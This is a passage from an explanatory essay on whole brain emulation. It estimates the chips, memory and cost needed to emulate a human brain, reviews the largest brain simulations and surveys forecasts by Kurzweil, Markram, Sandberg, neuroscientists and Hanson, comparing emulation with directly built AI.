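Synapses account for 98% of the work, so the total is still about 1.4 × 10^19. An H100, a chip that Nvidia makes for AI, does 6.7 × 10^13 ordinary operations a second. Running the model in real time would therefore take

1.4 × 10^19 ÷ (6.7 × 10^13) ≈ 200,000 chips

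This uses a count of 170 trillion synapses. With the rounder figure of 100 trillion, the answer would be about 124,000 chips.

A cluster's advertised speed can overstate how fast it would run an emulation. Colossus, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, began with 100,000 H100s and a theoretical speed of over 10^20 FLOP/s, seven times what the model needs. But the chips reach that speed only when multiplying large, full tables of numbers, as AI models do. Each neuron in a brain connects to only a tiny fraction of the others, so most entries in such a table would be zero. An emulation would have to use the chips' ordinary arithmetic units, and 100,000 H100s would then provide less than half the necessary speed.

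Simulating the body and its surroundings adds almost nothing to the computing power an emulation needs. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that simulating a world convincing to every sense would take several hundred trillion operations a second, less than a hundredth of a percent of the total for the brain.

### Skipping the idle synapses

Before a chip can update a synapse, it has to fetch the synapse's current state from memory. If that state takes up 16 bytes, reading all 170 trillion synapses 10,000 times a second means moving 2.7 × 10^19 bytes a second. An H100 can read about 3 × 10^12 bytes a second, so the emulation would need nine million of them. That is 45 times as many as the arithmetic requires, so the chips' arithmetic units would be idle most of the time.

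Almost all of this reading is wasted. If a neuron fires once a second, then in 9,999 out of 10,000 updates nothing new happens at its outgoing synapses. Their state just drifts back towards its resting value along a known curve. For a quantity x that was x0 when the last spike arrived,

x = x_rest + (x0 − x_rest) × e^(−t/τ)

where t is the time since that spike and τ sets how fast x recovers. The computer can leave the synapse alone until the next spike, then use the formula to jump straight to its current state. This takes about 100 operations per spike, compared with 80,000 a second for constant updating:

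synapses: 1.7 × 10^14 × 1 spike per second × 100 operations = 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s

Simulating the neurons still takes 3 × 10^17, because the equations for ion channels have no such shortcut. Even so, the total falls 44-fold to 3.2 × 10^17, or under 5,000 chips. Delivering spikes between chips and adding lasting learning could raise it to around 10^18, or 15,000 chips. The reduction is also smaller when neurons fire often, and most brain-simulation software for GPUs (the type of chip that includes the H100) doesn't yet support this method.

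### Memory and communication

Every synapse has to stay in memory whether it is busy or idle, so skipping updates saves no space. At 16 bytes each, 170 trillion synapses fill 2.7 petabytes. This is more than the 500 terabytes needed to list the brain's connections, partly because the list has fewer synapses and partly because a running synapse has a changing state as well as an address and a strength. Lasting learning might double the requirement to 32 bytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, which gives these totals:

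| How the model stores synapses | Petabytes | H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 32 bytes each, with learning | 5.4 | 68,000 |
| Less precise numbers | 3.5 | 44,000 |
| Less precise, and without the weakest 40% or so | 2 | 25,000 |
| Less precise, and without the weakest 70% or so | 1 | 12,500 |

A reasonable range is 10,000 to 40,000 chips, but the lower half depends on leaving out weak synapses. Nobody has tested whether a detailed brain model would still work without them, and omitting them might also lose some of the person's memories. Chips with twice the memory would halve all the numbers in the last column.

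Memory reading speed is still close to being a limit. At one spike per neuron per second, the chips would have to move about 10^16 bytes a second, which 3,600 H100s could do if the data were read in order. But each spike goes to thousands of synapses whose data is scattered across memory, and scattered reading may run at only 10% to 30% of full speed. At that rate, the emulation would need 12,000 to 36,000 chips, about as many as it needs for storage.

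The chips also have to stay synchronized. In an emulation running at human speed, they have 100 millionths of a second to finish each update and exchange spikes before starting the next. With 20,000 chips, each chip handles 4.3 million neurons, and the arithmetic takes about 11 millionths of a second if the chips use less precise numbers. At five times human speed, each step would have to finish in 20 millionths of a second, which might be enough time. At ten times human speed, the limit would be 10 millionths, less than the arithmetic alone takes. Adding chips would shorten the arithmetic, but at 100 times human speed the whole step would have to fit into a millionth of a second, about as long as one message takes to cross the network and return. Running an emulation thousands of times faster than a human would therefore require a very different kind of computer.

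Communication is also improving more slowly than arithmetic. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, chips' peak speed has tripled, while the speed at which they can read memory has grown 1.6-fold and the speed at which they can exchange data has grown 1.4-fold. Over ten years, arithmetic becomes 243 times faster, reading memory about 10 times faster and exchanging data about 5 times faster.

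Some companies make chips that work more like the brain, keeping memory beside the arithmetic units and computing only when a spike arrives. Intel's Hala Point, the largest such system that Zanichelli and colleagues mention, can hold 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. It would take 75 of these machines to hold a human brain's neurons, but about 1,300 to hold its synapses.

### The largest simulations so far

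Lu, Du and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as in a human brain, and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 GPUs (*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, 2022). They used simple integrate-and-fire neurons, like those in the fruit fly model, and updated them 1,000 times a second. The model took 65 seconds to simulate one second when its neurons fired 7 times a second, and 119 seconds when they fired 30 times a second. The often-quoted speed of 1/120 of real time therefore applies to an unusually active brain. Schons reports that the team simulated about five minutes of activity, which would take ten hours at that speed.

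Memory determined how many neurons each GPU could hold. The GPUs had about 224 terabytes in total, less than 5 bytes per simulated synapse. That helps explain why the model averaged only 556 synapses per neuron, whereas 170 trillion synapses would give each neuron about 2,000. The model also left out long-term learning and the delay before a spike reaches the next neuron.

The wiring was mostly guesswork. Lu and colleagues took MRI scans of a team member's brain and divided it into about 24,000 small blocks, each with 3.6 million neurons on average. The scans gave estimates of how strongly the blocks were connected, but did not show which direction signals travelled. The computer connected individual neurons at random to match those estimates.

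The team adjusted synapse strengths until the model's activity matched brain scans of the same man at rest, and reached a correlation of 0.93. This is weak evidence that the model is right, because they had fitted it to those scans. In a harder test, they fed the model signals derived from his visual cortex while he looked at pictures and rated how pleasant they were. The correlation then averaged 0.53 across the brain. A model with 200 million neurons could match the resting scans about as well as larger ones. Brain scans average over so many neurons that they can't show whether simulating the other 85.8 billion adds anything useful.

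Other researchers have simulated fewer neurons in more detail. In November 2025, the University of Electro-Communications (2025) in Japan announced a simulation of a whole mouse cortex on Fugaku, with almost 10 million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* explains that the model follows voltages and the flow of ions through many compartments in each branching neuron. One second of activity took about 32 seconds to compute, according to *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025). The researchers built the model from the Allen Institute's databases of cell types and connections, as GeekWire reports, rather than from one animal's connectome.

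This run allows a rough check on the 2008 table. A human brain has about 6,500 times as many synapses as the model, so simulating one at the same level of detail in real time would take

6,500 × 32 × 4 × 10^17 ≈ 8 × 10^22 FLOP/s

if the run used all of Fugaku and the work grew in proportion to the synapses. Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for the electrical level was 10^22. The two agree to within a factor of ten, which is close for a calculation made 17 years earlier, and Fugaku was certainly not working at its peak speed throughout.

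In March 2026, researchers at the Jülich Research Centre in Germany were preparing a simulation of 20 billion simple neurons and 100 trillion connections on JUPITER, then the world's fourth most powerful supercomputer. The simulation would have about as many neurons as the human cortex and twice as many connections as the Fudan model.

### Hardware or data?

The companies that train AI already own enough chips for a moderately detailed emulation. The first 100,000 H100s in Colossus could in principle hold two to ten of them. The *AI 2027* forecast put the world's AI chips at the equivalent of 40 million H100s by the end of 2026, enough for 1,000 to 4,000 human emulations if they ran nothing else. El Capitan, an American supercomputer with 5.4 petabytes of fast memory and a peak speed of 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s, could on paper hold one emulation and run it in real time. The software to run an emulation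 on these machines does not exist, and writing it would be a serious project.

Data are much scarcer than computing power. Schons points out that one chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple neurons, over six times as many as the roundworm has. If computing power had been the obstacle, somebody could have emulated the worm 40 years ago. The Fudan team also lacked data. A computer 120 times faster would have run their simulation in real time, but they would still have been guessing at the wiring.

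This would change if an emulation needed much more detail. Forty million H100s can do about 2.7 × 10^21 ordinary operations a second. A single brain at the electrical level of the 2008 table would need nearly four times that, and one that tracked proteins would need 37,000 times as much. Hardware would then delay emulation for decades, even with a perfect scan. Researchers don't need bigger computers to find out how much detail matters, because models of a worm or a fly fit on a single modern GPU, but they don't have enough recordings from the living animals.

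## Forecasts of when a human brain could be emulated

Early forecasters of brain emulation extended the trend in computing power, which was fairly predictable, and assumed that data about the brain would keep up. The best known is the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In Computerwoche's interview *Ray Kurzweil it will be everything*, he said that 10^16 calculations per second would be enough to emulate every region of the brain. He called the late 2020s a conservative estimate for a very accurate, detailed simulation of all the regions. O'Keefe (2013) asked him in *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?* how long it would take to build a functioning artificial brain, and he replied that he had consistently said 2029.

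He was about right on hardware, since a million dollars' worth of chips reached 10^16 operations per second in 2020. But he said the amount of data about the brain was doubling every year, which would be a trillionfold increase over 40 years. The rate at which researchers can record living neurons has risen only about 20,000-fold since the 1980s, doubling about every three years. Nobody has yet mapped even a mouse brain, so a detailed simulation of every human region by 2029 is now very unlikely.

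The 2029 date may be more plausible if an artificial brain only has to work on principles similar to those of a human brain. In a 2006 lecture, published as Kurzweil (2007), Kurzweil said he didn't think it was necessary to simulate every neuron. He gave later dates for copying a particular person. According to COSM's *Tech pioneer Ray Kurzweil we will merge with computers by 2045*, he told a 2019 audience that collecting everything in someone's brain would become possible in the 2030s. Live Science's *The Singularity Is Near* describes a 2013 conference, where Kurzweil spoke, built around the idea of uploading minds by 2045.

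### Markram and the Human Brain Project

On 22 July 2009, the neuroscientist Henry Markram told the TEDGlobal conference in Oxford that he was going to simulate the human brain in a computer, and said, "We can do it within 10 years." Ten years later, The Atlantic reported in *The Human Brain Project Hasn’t Lived Up to Its Promise* (2019) that he had not done it.

By then Markram had given a second date. As director of the Human Brain Project, which began in 2013 with a promise of €1 billion, he said it would reconstruct and simulate the human brain at the level of cells within a decade, the same timescale he had given in his first forecast four years earlier.

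Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* reports that in 2014 Markram and two colleagues on the executive committee cut much of the research on cognition, and 18 laboratories left. More than 150 scientists signed a protest letter, and in February 2015 the project's board voted to disband the committee. The project ended in September 2023 without a simulation of the whole brain, after most of a decade under new management and €607 million in funding.

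The Human Brain Project did produce useful science. Researchers made a three-dimensional atlas of about 200 brain regions and a model of part of the hippocampus with 5 million neurons, or one for every 17,000 in a human brain. They built personalised brain models to help surgeons find where epileptic seizures start, and recruited 356 patients for a test of these models. They also set up EBRAINS, a shared platform for brain data and simulation tools. The project's *Spotlights on major achievements* (2023) reports more than 2,500 publications.

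The quarrels wasted time, but Markram missed his date because even the full €1 billion would have been far too little to scan a human brain, and nobody knew how to record the activity of all its neurons. Timothy O'Leary, a Cambridge neuroscientist who was not involved in the project, doubts that it would have won its funding without such an ambitious goal. The date may therefore have helped to win the grant, which would make it weak evidence of when the work would be finished.

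### Sandberg's random draws

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to show the uncertainty instead of choosing one date. A Monte Carlo model repeats a calculation many times with randomly chosen inputs, and the spread of the answers shows how uncertain the result is. An emulation needs a computer that the project can afford, a way to scan the brain, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model. The slowest of these sets the date:

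emulation date = latest of (hardware date, scanning date, neuroscience date)

For each run, the computer draws:

- a level of biological detail, usually at or near the electrical level of the 2008 roadmap by Sandberg and Bostrom
- a computer budget between $1 million and $1 billion, with small and large budgets equally likely on a logarithmic scale
- a curve for the future price of computing, fitted to a random sample of past prices and levelling off eventually
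- a year within the next 30 when serious work on scanning begins
- the time from then to a successful scan, typically about 10 years, give or take 10
- the time from then to adequate neuroscience, with a much wider spread of 30 years.

Suppose a run draws the electrical level, which needs 10^22 FLOP/s, and a budget of $100 million. The project must wait until a dollar buys 10^14 FLOP/s, which might happen in 2048 on that run's curve. If research begins in 2030, and scanning takes 12 years and neuroscience 25, scanning is ready in 2042 and neuroscience in 2055. The run's forecast is 2055, the latest of the three dates.

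Sandberg did this 100,000 times. Of the runs that produced an emulation, a quarter did so by 2053, half by 2064 and three quarters by 2080. Only 2.4% did so before 2040. Early dates are rare because all three things must be ready first. If each had an independent 50% chance of being ready by 2050, the chance that all three would be ready by then would be only one in eight.

In 20% of the runs, computing never became cheap enough, and the median date of 2064 excludes those runs. If they count as failures, the chance of an emulation by 2064 is 40%, and it reaches 50% only around 2072. Sandberg warns against reading the 20% as a serious estimate of the chance that emulation is impossible.

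The results depend heavily on the computing data and the curve fitted to them:

| Computing prices | Runs that never succeed | Middle half of dates | Median | Hardware arrives last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main data, levelling off | 20% | 2053–2080 | 2064 | 56% |
| Older data, levelling off | 51% | 2047–2074 | 2059 | 32% |
| Exponential curve, no levelling off | none | 2101–2129 | 2115 | nearly always |

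The second row has the earliest median but the lowest chance of success. More than half its runs fail, so the overall chance of an emulation never reaches 50%.

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Computing cost floor soon*, criticised an earlier version of the model that used the older data. He found it very implausible that computing would permanently stop getting cheaper within a few decades, or that the money available for a project would never grow. This is a good objection, but Sandberg's exponential curve, which has no floor, gives a median 51 years later than the main version because it follows the slow long-term trend in prices and largely ignores a speed-up after 2000.

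Hardware now looks less likely to be the last requirement to be met, because AI companies already own enough chips for a moderately detailed emulation. The forecast therefore depends more on when the neuroscience will be ready. Sandberg considers that date the hardest to estimate, and his figure for it is a guess. If hardware were the last obstacle, people would have some warning, because researchers would emulate small animals first. If neuroscience were the last obstacle, the missing discovery could come suddenly, when computers were already cheap enough to run many copies of an emulation.

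*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI forecasts for the research organisation RAND, attributes a forecast of "50 percent by 2064" to the 2008 roadmap. The number almost certainly comes from the 2014 model. Earlier versions of that model gave a median of 2059, which became 2064 only when Sandberg changed the computing data. His median also assumes that emulation will eventually be achieved, a condition the quoted forecast omits.

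### What neuroscientists expect

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024. Thirty-three had published on the physical basis of memory, and the other 279 came from the abstract lists of a computational neuroscience conference. Response rates were only 12% for the first group and 7% for the second. The invitation mentioned memory but not emulation, so enthusiasts for emulation are less likely to have been over-represented.

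The survey counted a model as an emulation only if nobody could tell its behaviour from the original's. Respondents imagined that a laboratory had preserved an animal's brain perfectly, using chemicals and cold, and gave the probability that each of these things was possible in theory:

| What researchers would have | What they would try to do | Median probability |
|---|---|---|
| The preserved brain | decode at least some long-term memories | 41% |
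| A map of the brain, and recordings from other animals of the same species | make an emulation with the original's long-term memories | 40% |
| A map of the brain, and recordings from the same animal when alive | make an emulation with the original's long-term memories | 62% |

The median of 41% summarizes the answers poorly because they clustered around 10% and 75%. Memory specialists were somewhat more doubtful than the others, with a median of 30% against 50%, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

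Respondents also gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that someone would have emulated at least one member of a species. The medians were:

| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The 2125 date for humans is imprecise because respondents had to choose from a list of years that jumped from 2095 to 2125 and then to 2150. An answer of 2125 could mean any year from about 2110 to 2137.

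The forecast gap between mouse and human emulation is also three times the gap between worm and mouse. Neuron counts alone can't explain this, because a mouse has over 200,000 times as many neurons as the worm, while a human has only about 1,200 times as many as a mouse. One likely reason is that researchers can alter a mouse's genes, record from its brain for weeks and then kill it for a scan, but can do very little of this to a person.

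Experts on memory aren't necessarily good at predicting technology a century ahead. The survey also took place before AI systems began solving famous open problems in mathematics, so some respondents may have underestimated how much AI could help. But the respondents know how slowly brain experiments usually go, and they had less reason than Markram to name an early date.

*Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025) reports forecasts from a small group of people who work on preserving bodies and brains for possible revival. Of these, 64% expected emulation to become available before either cell repair or molecular nanotechnology. They were choosing among ways to revive someone, so the result is weak evidence of when emulation will be possible.

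### Schons's three steps

Schons builds his forecast from smaller brains to larger ones, with each step depending on success at the one before:

| Brain | When | Cost | If things go less well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insect or young fish | 2029–2034 | about $100 million | |
| Mouse | 2030s | about $1 billion | 10 years later, 10 times the cost |
| Human | late 2040s | tens of billions of dollars | 20 to 50 years later, 10 times the cost |

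Schons calls these dates and budgets optimistic. He bases the insect estimate on dozens of conversations with experts and on trends in the technology. With its error bars, the human date ranges from the late 2040s to the late 2090s, which includes Sandberg's median but ends before the neuroscientists' median.

Schons's budget for emulating a human brain looks low even for an optimistic estimate. He estimates that the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion at today's equipment prices, more than he allows for the whole emulation. Both figures can be right only if scanning gets much cheaper by the 2040s.

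Schons's forecast is also for a generic emulation, which would combine data from many brains. He considers the further step of copying a particular person more speculative and gives no date for it.

For extracting human knowledge, the difference between emulating a generic brain and emulating a particular person's matters more than a ten-year shift in the forecast. A generic emulation would have nobody's memories, so it might have to learn much as a child does. That would take about 20 years at human speed and require correct rules for updating the emulation as it learns. Extracting what someone already knows would require a map of that person's own brain, but researchers might be able to use other people's brains to work out how each type of cell behaves. The neuroscientists gave a similar approach a 40% chance of working in animals.

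### Forecasting sites

The available figures from forecasting sites date from 2025 or earlier. Traders on a play-money market called *Human whole brain emulation before 2100?* put the chance at 80%. They are much more hopeful than the neuroscientists, even though the market's test is strange and demanding. More than 75% of philosophers of mind would have to agree that the emulated person's identity had survived, and they might not agree even if the emulation were perfect. Traders also have little reason to correct a wrong price when the market won't pay out until 2100.

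Metaculus, where people make forecasts without trading, has two more specific questions. On *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened?*, 49 forecasters gave a median probability of 1.5%, with a range from 0.1% to 30%. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. On *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route*, which is about the route to human-level digital intelligence, 429 forecasters also gave a median of 1.5%.

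*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 experts about computers capable of subjective experience. The experts thought brain simulations were the kind of system most likely to be capable of it in principle, but expected AI made by machine learning to achieve it first.

### Why the dates are so far apart

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as success. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, notes that expert timelines are generally for simulating a brain for a few seconds, which is too short to be useful. The neuroscientists were asked about an emulation whose behaviour nobody could tell from the original's. Another market, *Will a successful human brain uploading technology be developed* before 2040, requires a scan that captures at least 90% of the neurons, synapses and glia, and an emulation that keeps the person's memory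 and personality. An emulation could meet Schons's standard without meeting this market's or the one given to the neuroscientists.

Forecasters also combine the parts differently. In Sandberg's model, scanning and neuroscience start in the same year and proceed in parallel, so only the slower one affects the date. In the example above, scanning takes 12 years from 2030 and neuroscience takes 25, so both are finished by 2055. If neuroscience could not start until scanning was done, the two would take 37 years and the date would be 2067.

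The truth probably lies between Schons's three steps and Sandberg's model. Researchers can study how neurons learn before anyone scans a whole brain. But scanning destroys the brain, so they would want a working mouse emulation before scanning a human, to make sure the scans record everything an emulation needs. Schons's steps allow for this delay, but Sandberg's model doesn't represent it separately.

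Schons's dates also assume that funding will grow, so they are as much a forecast of funding as of technology. The 2026 memo estimates that brain emulation itself receives low tens of millions of dollars a year, and Zanichelli and colleagues think fewer than 500 people work directly on it. At $30 million a year, paying for his mouse emulation would take 33 years, and paying for a $30 billion human emulation would take 1,000. A sudden billion dollars would help less than it seems, because hiring and training people and building laboratories takes years.

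The largest uncertainty is how much AI could speed things up. Suppose a share p of the remaining time is laboratory work that AI cannot hurry, and AI makes everything else k times faster. Then

new time = old time × (p + (1 − p) ÷ k)

Schons's date for a human emulation is about 22 years away. If AI made the rest of the work 100 times faster, the results would be:

| Share that AI cannot hurry | Years left | Date |
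|---|---|---|
| 80% | 17.6 | 2044 |
| 50% | 11.1 | 2037 |
| 20% | 4.6 | 2031 |

Nobody has measured this share. Schons thinks it is large, because the main obstacles involve handling tissue, and chemistry and physics limit how fast that can be done. The work has dozens of steps that depend on one another, and many require manual skills that take years to learn. Expensive equipment and the ethics of using human brain tissue also cause delays.

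More equipment can speed up only some laboratory work. Twelve times as many microscopes could image a brain in a month instead of a year, but neurons grown for experiments would still need one to three months to mature, and preparing a brain for scanning would still take several weeks. The 2026 memo adds up delays like these and concludes that even with superintelligent AI and about $10 billion of equipment, a human emulation would take at least six months and quite possibly more than a year.

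## Emulation compared with building AI directly

A plan that starts with superintelligent AI and ends with an emulation reverses the order some forecasters once expected. They thought building a mind from scratch would need discoveries that nobody knew how to make, while copying a brain would need only better scanners, faster computers and more cell biology, all of which were improving steadily. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a set of discussion notes on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom judged that steady progress could deliver the technologies for emulation by very roughly mid-century.

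### Hanson's argument for copying first

Robin Hanson, the economist who criticised Sandberg's hardware forecast, was the strongest advocate of this order. He compared emulation to moving an old program to a new computer. Programmers could watch the old program, guess how it works and write a new one that does the same. Or they could write an emulator, which makes the new computer behave like the old one, and run the old program unchanged without understanding it.

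Hanson told the science journalist John Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that engineers could emulate a brain without knowing how its cells together produce thought. They would need cheap computers, scans with enough spatial and chemical detail, and a model of how each type of brain cell processes signals. He expected all of this within roughly a century.

He thought AI built in the usual way would take much longer. Hanson had worked in AI research from 1985 to 1993, and in 2012 he asked a few people with 20 years in the field how far their part of it had moved towards human ability in that time. Hanson, in *AI Progress Estimate*, put his own area at 5–10% of the distance, and the others roughly agreed. He went on adding researchers' answers until 2017. If a field covers p per cent of the distance in 20 years and continues at the same pace, then

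years left = 20 × (100 − p) ÷ p

| Field | Researcher | Distance covered in 20 years | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language processing | Claire Cardie, 2013 | 20% | 80 |
| Knowledge representation | Murray Shanahan, 2012 | 10% | 180 |
| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | 5% | 380 |
| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar, 2014 | under 1% | over 1,980 |
| Explanations people can understand | Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | under 0.5% | over 3,980 |

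The typical answer of 5–10% implies that building AI directly would take 180 to 380 years, which matches the two to four centuries in Hanson's *Researcher Returns Diminish*. On these numbers, emulation would come first even if it took a hundred years.

Hanson's survey was a poor basis for such a long forecast. Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, noted that researchers asked directly for a date said human-level AI was 30 or 40 years away. That is hard to reconcile with the survey's estimate that 5–10% of the distance had been covered in the previous 20 years. One possible explanation, she suggested, is that his small sample happened to consist of people who worked in slow fields or were hard to impress.

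The formula also assumes a constant pace. If the distance covered doubles every five years instead, a field that has covered 5% of it reaches human level in about 22 years, not 380. Hanson asked about acceleration, and at first nearly everyone reported none. But the three researchers he added to his list between July 2015 and July 2016 all said that progress had sped up in the last few years, which was early evidence against his forecast.

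In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson still thought that AI was probably at least a century away and unlikely to be "lumpy" enough to arrive without much warning. Training large networks on huge amounts of text then improved translation, question answering, programming and much else within a few years. People who each judge past progress in one field cannot easily foresee a method that advances many fields at once.

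Hanson also bet on his forecast with Joshua Fox. Hanson wins if emulations are the main kind of AGI when AGI first controls more computing power than biological humans do, counting their brains. The stake is whatever $3,000 invested in a stock-market fund has grown to by then. The bet could take years to settle even if AI surpasses people soon, because 8 billion brains, at Carlsmith's 10^15 operations per second each, have about 200 times the peak computing power of 40 million H100 chips. Hanson made another bet with Matthew Barnett, one of the two researchers behind the Direct Approach. In an October 2024 copy of Barnett's forecasting page for that bet, *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*, 71 forecasters gave Hanson a 3% chance.

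Some critics accepted that emulations might come first but thought de novo AI would follow within hours, because a million emulated researchers could each think a million times faster than a human. Hanson replied that running an emulation a million times faster would cost at least a million times as much, and that research progress seems to grow with roughly the square root of the number of researchers, so a hundred times as many researchers would achieve only ten times as much. He expected an economy of emulations to double in size every month, and de novo AI to catch up after about ten doublings. He thought emulations would run fast enough to live through a century in each of those ten months.

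Living through a century in a month means running 1,200 times faster than a human. On present chips, a moderately detailed emulation could run at about five times human speed, so it would live through about four years in those ten months rather than a thousand. Hanson's age of emulations needs either a very different computer or a much simpler model of the brain.

### Birds and brains

The usual reply to Hanson is that engineers built aircraft by working out how wings produce lift, without copying birds' feathers. Aircraft lack some of birds' abilities, such as landing on a twig, but can carry 300 people across an ocean. AI developers might likewise find a few principles of intelligence and leave out most of what neurons do.

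This reply accepts Hanson's assumption that building AI requires understanding intelligence, but it turned out to require much less understanding than he thought. Hanson was comparing emulation with software that people write by hand. Developers of a language model choose a network and a training goal, and training finds the settings, so they can build a model that translates Finnish without knowing how it does so. Emulation therefore lost its main advantage, and the comparison came to depend on which method could get its data sooner. The web supplied trillions of words, while nobody has yet recorded every neuron in a freely moving worm.

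Critics also argued that brain research would help people build AI from scratch long before anyone could copy a whole brain. Someone who worked out how a patch of cortex learns could use the method in an ordinary program without scanning anyone. Hanson doubted this, comparing it to learning to program by reading other people's tangled code. He did not think it would make AI progress even twice as fast as progress elsewhere.

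His view on this has held up better than his critics' so far. An appendix to the 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* lists 20 major advances in deep learning and rates how much each owed to neuroscience. It rates the debt as strong for only two (the idea of a neural network in 1958 and the convolutional networks of 1989, which process images), weak for five, and absent for the other 13, including the transformer design behind today's language models. The ratings are rough, and Claude helped produce them, but they would have to be very different to show that brain research drove recent progress. AI built directly pulled ahead of emulation mostly for other reasons.

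Leading AI researchers had not expected much from emulation. Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller asked several groups to choose from a list the research approaches that might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* reports that none of the respondents from among the 100 most-cited authors in AI chose whole-brain emulation, but 46% of a group from AGI conferences did. The groups gave very similar answers about the other approaches. Respondents could choose more than one approach, so the 46% were not necessarily predicting that emulation would come first.

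### Cotra's use of the brain as a yardstick

Researchers can also use the brain's computing power to forecast progress in AI built without emulation. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, assumed that a trained network would match a person's abilities once it used about as much computing power as a brain, and asked when developers could afford to train such a network.

She started from Carlsmith's estimate of about 10^15 operations per second for the brain and raised it to allow for human engineers being less efficient than evolution. *Paul Christiano*, a wiki page that draws on the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts this increase at one order of magnitude, to 10^16. She also compared existing AI with animals. DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft used about as much computing power as a honeybee's brain, and she thought the two were about equally impressive. The blog's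 author could not see how to compare winning an online game with the things a bee can do, such as stinging.

The harder step is to get from running a network to training it. One of Cotra's reference points was the computing a human brain does while growing up. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so with the penalty included

10^16 operations per second × 10^9 seconds = 10^25 operations

At the other extreme, she considered the computing done by all the nervous systems in evolutionary history, about 10^41 operations. Most of her estimates lay in between and depended on how much experience a network needs before it can tell whether it has done a long task well. She combined them with trends in chip prices, algorithms and spending, and got a median date of about 2050 for AI that would transform the economy. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

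GPT-4 passed the childhood figure of 10^25 operations in 2023, with an estimated 2 × 10^25. It could not do most human jobs, so a childhood's worth of computing was not enough with the methods of the time. The largest training runs since then have used about 6 × 10^26 operations, which is 60 times the childhood figure but less than a hundred-trillionth of the evolutionary one. Models trained at this scale can do work that very few people can. The evolutionary figure now looks irrelevant, and even 2040 looks late. Cotra's method has still held up much better than Hanson's, because computing power grew roughly as expected and she could revise the date when it became clear how much that growth was improving AI.

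### De novo AI in late 2026

AI built directly has started to solve famous open problems in mathematics, partly because its developers trained models on tasks where a computer can check the answer.

That kind of practice may help less with work that people have to judge. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, who estimated that models would need 10,000 years of it, pointed out that a model could become excellent at writing precisely specified software and still be poor at management. If such a gap lasts, it gives emulation its best opportunity, because an emulated manager or diplomat would bring a person's judgement to work that no computer can mark. But living managers and diplomats already do this and are much cheaper to employ.

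### Forty thousand dollars an hour

An emulation would need roughly 20,000 H100 chips, mainly to hold its synapses in memory. Renting a chip costs about $2 an hour, so

20,000 chips × $2 = $40,000 an hour

The 2026 memo compares this with a senior worker who costs $200 an hour. Running the emulation at five times human speed would get five hours of work out of each hour's rent, if the same chips could keep up. The comparison with the worker then depends on how many chips the emulation needs:

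| Chips | Rent per hour | Cost of an hour's work at 5 times human speed | Compared with a $200 worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $20,000 | $4,000 | 20–100 times as much |
| 20,000 | $40,000 | $8,000 | 40–200 times as much |
| 40,000 | $80,000 | $16,000 | 80–400 times as much |

The last column ranges from five times human speed to ordinary human speed. Even the cheapest case is 20 times too expensive. Hanson recognised this problem in a 2008 post, reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He wrote that an emulation that costs more than any human wage, after adjusting for speed, would have little direct value, while one that costs less than most wages would be worth trillions of dollars.

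The gap between the price of running an emulation and human wages might close. The price at human speed has to fall 200-fold to reach $200 an hour. The 2008 roadmap gives two rates of improvement, tenfold every 3.7 years and tenfold every 6.4 years. If the price fell at those rates, it would reach $200 an hour in 9 or 15 years. However, the rates were for computing speed, and the number of chips an emulation needs depends on memory.

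The cost gap with AI is far wider, and cheaper chips would not close it in the same way because they make AI cheaper too. A 2,000-word document takes about 3,000 tokens, which cost 3 to 9 cents at $10 to $30 per million. An emulation that wrote it in three hours would cost $120,000, over a million times as much. This comparison understates AI's cost, since many models produce a lot of hidden reasoning before they answer. With 100,000 tokens of reasoning, the document would cost $1 to $3, and the emulation would still be at least 40,000 times as expensive. The emulation's 20,000 chips could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model at once.

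A high price matters less if an emulation is the only way to get the knowledge, for instance because the person has died. Running an emulation at human speed for the 280 hours of talk that might convey someone's private knowledge would cost $11 million. Conveying a billion bits at 10 bits per second would take 28,000 hours and cost $1.1 billion. Neither figure includes the cost of the scan. Interviewing the same person for 280 hours while they were alive would cost $56,000 at $200 an hour.

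### Compressing an emulation

All these prices assume that the computer tracks every neuron and synapse. Hanson expected engineers to quickly make the first emulations several orders of magnitude more efficient by simplifying them and checking that they stayed sane. Carlsmith's estimate suggests this may be possible. If 10^15 operations per second can do what a brain does, an emulation that needs 10^18 uses a thousand times as many as necessary. A thousandfold saving would bring the price down to $40 an hour, a fifth of what the senior worker costs.

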